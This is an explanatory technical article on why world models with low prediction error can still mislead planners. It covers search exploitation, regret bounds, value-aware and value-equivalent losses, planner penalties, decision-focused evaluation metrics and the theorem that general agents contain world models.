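All three rows have the same one-step error. Contact can make the factor large, because if the disc's predicted position is slightly off when it meets the block's corner, the predicted block may turn the wrong way. Errors can also spread between features, since a small error in speed adds to the position error at every later step.

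The usual remedy is to train on rollouts instead of single steps. In experiments by You et al., this raised average success on Push-T from 84.7% to 91.3% and made almost no difference on TwoRoom. Their theory predicts no change in success, because rollout training still uses only recorded actions. The Push-T result appears to conflict with that prediction, but each average covers only three training runs, and one weak run accounts for part of the gap.

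### The search finds flattering errors

Suppose 300 plans all have a true cost of 1, and the model's predictions have independent random errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The lowest predicted cost will on average be about 0.29 too low. With 9,000 plans, it will be about 0.38 too low. The model is the same in both cases, but searching more plans selects a prediction with a larger error on average. The cross-entropy method can make this worse, because it samples later plans near the earlier ones with the lowest predicted costs and may move further into a region where the model is wrong.

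Researchers call this model exploitation. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem has long been known in reinforcement learning and that better average accuracy doesn't prevent it.

### How much a planner can lose

You and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let $D(u)$ be the true cost of a plan $u$ and $\hat D(u)$ its predicted cost. The planner chooses the plan $\hat u$ with the lowest predicted cost, while $u^*$ is the plan with the lowest true cost. Let $G$ be the largest gap between predicted and true cost among all the plans considered. The proof takes three steps:

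1. The chosen plan's true cost is at most $G$ above its predicted cost: $D(\hat u) \le \hat D(\hat u) + G$.
2. No plan looked cheaper than the chosen one: $\hat D(\hat u) \le \hat D(u^*)$.
3. The best plan's predicted cost is at most $G$ above its true cost: $\hat D(u^*) \le D(u^*) + G$.

Together they give

$$D(\hat u) \le D(u^*) + 2G$$

The chosen plan therefore costs at most $2G$ more than the best one. Here is a case with two plans:

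| Plan | Predicted cost | True cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The planner picks B, which has a cost of 3.0, over A, which has a cost of 1.1, so it loses 1.9. The largest gap is 2.8, so the bound is 5.6. The loss would reach the bound only if the model also overestimated the best plan's cost by the full gap and the two plans then had equal predicted costs.

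The direction of the error matters, because if the model had overestimated B by 2.8 instead, predicting 5.8, the planner would have chosen A and lost nothing. You et al. call a bad plan that looks good a "hole", and argue that only such underestimates do harm. This is true of bad plans, but overestimating the best plan can also cause a loss. Predicting 3.5 for A, for example, would make the planner choose B even if the model's prediction for B were perfect. There are usually many good plans, though, and overestimates do harm only if they make all of them look bad, while a single hole can be enough to mislead the search.

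#### Where the theory stops

The three steps make no assumptions about the model, but computing $G$ requires the true cost of every plan. To estimate it, You et al. assume that the learned dynamics are linear and that the one-step error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the recorded data. Neither assumption fits Push-T well, since LeWorldModel's predictor is a transformer and contact changes the motion abruptly. In artificial systems built for the theory, the resulting bound held but was very loose. It allowed a loss of 20.5 where the planner lost 0.61, and 564 where it lost 11.9.

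They also argue that a completely linear predictor has no holes, because its predicted cost forms a single bowl. The bottom of that bowl can still be in the wrong place. On TwoRoom, for example, a linear predictor trained on free movement would predict that the dot passes through the wall.

Finally, the true cost in this theorem measures distance between representations, not success at the task. A planner could have a gap of zero and still fail if the encoder places the wrong states close to the goal. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* found this kind of failure on OGBench-Cube, where distance to the encoded goal was itself a poor guide.

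### A wrong action can fit better than the right one

*Action-Consequence Alignment* shows how an ordinary prediction error can lead to a bad choice of action. The researchers took 10,000 recorded transitions from each of four environments, including Push-T. Keeping the starting frame and outcome fixed, they moved the action given to the model slightly in the direction that lowered the prediction error. In many cases, the model's prediction for the altered action was closer to the recorded outcome than its prediction for the original action. They then restored the simulator to the recorded state and executed 1,000 such actions for each model, environment and step size. On average, these actions ended measurably away from the recorded outcome.

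For example, suppose a dot starts at 0 on a line, and an action of 1 moves it to 1. A model that always predicts a position 0.1 too low will predict 0.9 for an action of 1, and 1 for an action of 1.1. A planner using this model to reach 1 would therefore choose 1.1 and overshoot.

Such alternatives are unsurprising very close to the recorded action, because almost any imperfect model that responds to actions will have them there. It is more worrying that they often remained when the researchers made the change five times larger, and that the physical miss grew with it. An ideal predictor would not behave this way. The paper proves that such a predictor's expected error is higher for another action than for the true one, by the squared distance between the two actions' average outcomes.

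The proposed remedy adds a penalty to training and needs no new data. For each batch, the training program uses the same small step to find an alternative to each recorded action, and applies the penalty when the alternatives fit better on average than the recorded actions. The table gives success rates in percent for LeWorldModel and for the inverse-dynamics model from *Sensorimotor World Models*.

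| Test | LeWorldModel | With penalty | Inverse-dynamics model | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, strict | 73.8 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 95.8 |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 67.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 71.4 |
| Push-T | 81.0 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Cube, strict | 30.8 | 34.0 | 66.2 | 72.4 |

Results were better with the penalty in every comparison, but the small gains should be treated with caution. The researchers chose the penalty's two settings separately for each test from 12 combinations, while the original models kept their published settings. They also repeated the tests with different random seeds for the planner, but not with different training runs. Tuning and variation between training runs are less likely to explain the gain of almost 14 points on TwoRoom.

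### Losses that weight errors by their effect

A more radical response is to stop penalising errors that don't affect decisions. In reinforcement learning, a value function $V$ gives the total future reward an agent can expect from each state. Farahmand and colleagues proposed value-aware model learning in 2017. As *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, its loss penalises a prediction by the difference it makes to the value:

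$$L_V = \left(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat p}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}[V(s')]\right)^2$$

Here $p$ gives the true probabilities of the next state $s'$, and $\hat p$ gives the model's. If the model predicts the wrong state for a lamp that doesn't affect future reward, the loss is zero.

$V$ is unknown before the agent has learned the task. The 2017 version therefore uses a class of possible value functions and penalises the worst error that any of them would produce. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for suitably smooth value functions this amounts to measuring the distance between the predicted and true distributions, using a distance that reflects value. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) notes that guarding against the worst case makes the loss conservative. A 2018 version instead uses the agent's current estimate of $V$,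 and updates the model and the estimate in turn.

*Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a value function that is the same everywhere, for which a model chosen at random is as good as any other. An agent that has not yet found any reward may have a value estimate much like this, and its model then learns little or nothing from a value-aware loss. In practice, according to *λ-models* (2023), value-aware losses can be too unstable alone and improve greatly with an additional loss, such as prediction of the next representation, so ordinary prediction remains useful even when the aim is to estimate value well.

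#### Models that are equivalent for a purpose

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Grimm and colleagues, makes the idea exact. A standard way to estimate the value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is to add the immediate reward $r$ to the discounted value of the next state:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, and $v$ is any function that assigns numbers to states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result with both models for every policy and function in those sets.

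Suppose a push brings the block to the goal 80% of the time and knocks it off the table otherwise. The goal is worth 1, the floor is worth 0, there is no immediate reward, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Under the true model, the value of the push is $0.9 \times (0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0) = 0.72$. A model that always predicts a block almost at the goal, in a position worth 0.8, also gives 0.72. This model would have a poor prediction loss because it never predicts either real outcome, but it gives the correct value for the push.

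Training for value equivalence can help a small network because the network can use its capacity to model only what affects value estimates. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) cites experiments in which models trained this way outperformed conventional models of the same capacity. MuZero, a game-playing system from 2020, used a related loss. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) describes this type of loss as comparing the value of the state the model predicts several steps ahead with an estimate that starts from the real state at that later step.

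A lighter option is to predict the immediate reward alongside the next representation, as Pendharkar did. This is only a partial substitute for predicting value, given the earlier result of Rakelly and colleagues.

### Repairs that need no reward

A planner can also allow for its model's weaknesses. You and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for leaving familiar states, so that the planner minimises

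$$\hat D(u) + \lambda\, r(u)$$

where $r(u)$ estimates how far the plan's predicted states lie from the recorded data. In the example with two plans, suppose plan A stays within the data and plan B ends at a distance of 1 from it. With $\lambda = 1$, plan B's cost rises from 0.2 to 1.2 and the planner chooses A. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it would still choose B. If $\lambda$ is too large, the agent never does anything the recordings don't already show, even when the model is right about an unfamiliar plan. You and colleagues did not test the penalty on a trained agent.

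A planner can also use several models and penalise plans on which they disagree, since at least one model must be wrong. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) puts the costs that several checkpoints assign to each plan on a common scale and combines them, so that one model's mistake is less likely to make a bad plan look good. Averaging four models with independent errors would halve the typical error, but checkpoints trained on the same data probably share many errors, which averaging can't remove. *D-JEPA* (2026) instead trains its model to recognise which of several competing predicted futures should guide the agent.

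Collecting new data addresses the cause more directly, because the model can train on the real outcomes of plans it rates highly. *Action-Consequence Alignment* tested this with models trained on 5% of the original recordings for Reacher and Cube. Twice during training, the researchers executed altered actions that the model rated highly and added the true outcomes to the data. This improved planning more than adding the same number of randomly altered actions from the same starting states. The method requires returning to an exact earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but difficult with real objects. It also requires interaction, so existing recordings alone are not enough.

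### Measuring decisions

A developer who can't change how a model is trained can still evaluate it differently. You and colleagues computed a score on states the planner reaches. This score requires the true outcomes of the candidate actions, so it takes much more work to compute than a loss on recordings. It was no better than the planner's success for choosing checkpoints, so its main use may be diagnosis. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compares how error is distributed within models that have the same total error, so differences in planning can't be explained by one model predicting better overall. It reports that the decision-relevant part of the error predicts planning quality.

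Yu and colleagues propose that developers first state what a world model is for, including the tasks, the type of agent, the available actions and the planning horizon. Three of their measures bear directly on the causes above:

- **Interventional error.** Return to the same state several times, execute different actions, and compare the real results with the predictions. This would expose the model from an earlier section that expects pedestrians to stay away if the car doesn't brake.
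- **Ranking accuracy.** Let the model estimate how well several policies perform, run the policies for real, and count the pairs that the model puts in the right order.
- **Exploitability gap.** Optimise a plan or a policy against the model, execute it, and compare the result with the prediction. For plan B the gap is $3.0 - 0.2 = 2.8$.

Yu and colleagues reviewed roughly forty works that use world models to plan, train or evaluate agents, and found essentially none that reported the exploitability gap. They checked the main metrics but not every appendix, so they may have missed a few. The omission is odd because planning agents already produce most of the necessary numbers. A planner has the predicted cost of the plan it executes, and encoding the final frame gives the actual cost. Comparing different encoders would require physical units, such as the block's distance from its target.

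The other measures take a lot of resources to run on real robots. As a feasible minimum, Yu and colleagues suggest a few repeated starts on simple tasks, three to five policies of clearly different strength, and a check of whether the plans the model rates highest succeed. This test can catch a badly misleading model but is too small to tell which of two good models is better.

### The price of fitting one task

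Value-aware training has a drawback for an agent meant to learn before anyone chooses its task. A model that is value-equivalent for pushing a block may leave out a lamp entirely. If the next task is to wait until the lamp comes on, the model is useless and the agent must learn again. By contrast, Sobal and colleagues' reward-free planner could switch from seeking a state to avoiding it without retraining.

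The mathematics of value equivalence supports this objection. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) explains that as the set of policies and value functions shrinks, the number of equivalent models can only grow, so a simpler model can be enough. But Grimm and colleagues proved that only the true model is equivalent for all policies and all functions. A developer who wants a model for every possible task would therefore have to predict everything.

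Between these extremes, an algorithm can generate goals from the recordings, as the first section described, and learn values for reaching them without human scores. *VPFlow* (2026) applies value prediction to this kind of goal reaching. During its training, a model that predicted its own next representation had a lower prediction error than the value-predicting model but planned worse. On a cube task with images, that error fell almost to zero, but the agent never reached the goal. This is weaker evidence against ordinary prediction than it seems, because the representation had collapsed and the architecture, unlike LeWorldModel, had no safeguard against collapse.

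Goals drawn from recordings are also limited by what was recorded. If the lamp never changed in the recordings, no recorded goal distinguishes on from off. For an agent with an open-ended purpose, it seems better to keep the general prediction loss and work on planner penalties, new data and tests of the agent's decisions, since these don't require the model to discard information. The case for value-aware training is much stronger when the task is fixed and the network is small.

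### Competence at many goals requires a model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a converse to the idea examined so far, that a good predictor makes a good agent. Any agent that succeeds at a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate predictive model, even if nobody trained it to predict.

The proof extracts the agent's model by offering the agent bets. Suppose a push works with an unknown probability $P$. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can satisfy in two ways: start with action $a$ and then have the push work at most $k$ times in 100 tries, or start with action $b$ and then have it work more than $k$ times. If $P = 0.7$, a competent agent starts with $b$ when $k = 50$ and with $a$ when $k = 90$. It switches from $b$ to $a$ near $k = 70$, which reveals $P$. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome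 recovers the whole model from behaviour alone.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If it achieves every goal of up to $n$ successive parts at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, the recovered probability $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.07 when $P = 0.7$. When $P = 0.01$, the limit is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a capable agent may never have learned that such a rare event can happen.

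The theorem assumes that the world is finite, that the agent observes all of it, and that the agent doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the last two assumptions, which brings the result closer to an agent with a camera, and proves that a smaller range of goals is enough. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the extraction in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't guarantee an accurate model, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

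The theorem shows that a competent agent contains a model. This doesn't make prediction loss a good measure of competence, because a model with a low average error can still mislead a planner in all the ways described above. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or that any part of its network resembles a predictor. A cloned policy trained without a prediction loss would contain such a model if it were competent at enough goals.

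It also does not apply to every competent agent. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach in a single step even if we can infer nothing about the world's probabilities from its behaviour. An agent that only moves one block to one target may likewise need very little of the model. This agrees with value equivalence, where the model can omit less as the range of tasks widens.

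The theorem also limits the error separately for every state and action, however rare they are in the recordings, whereas a held-out loss can be low because the model is right about the common ones.
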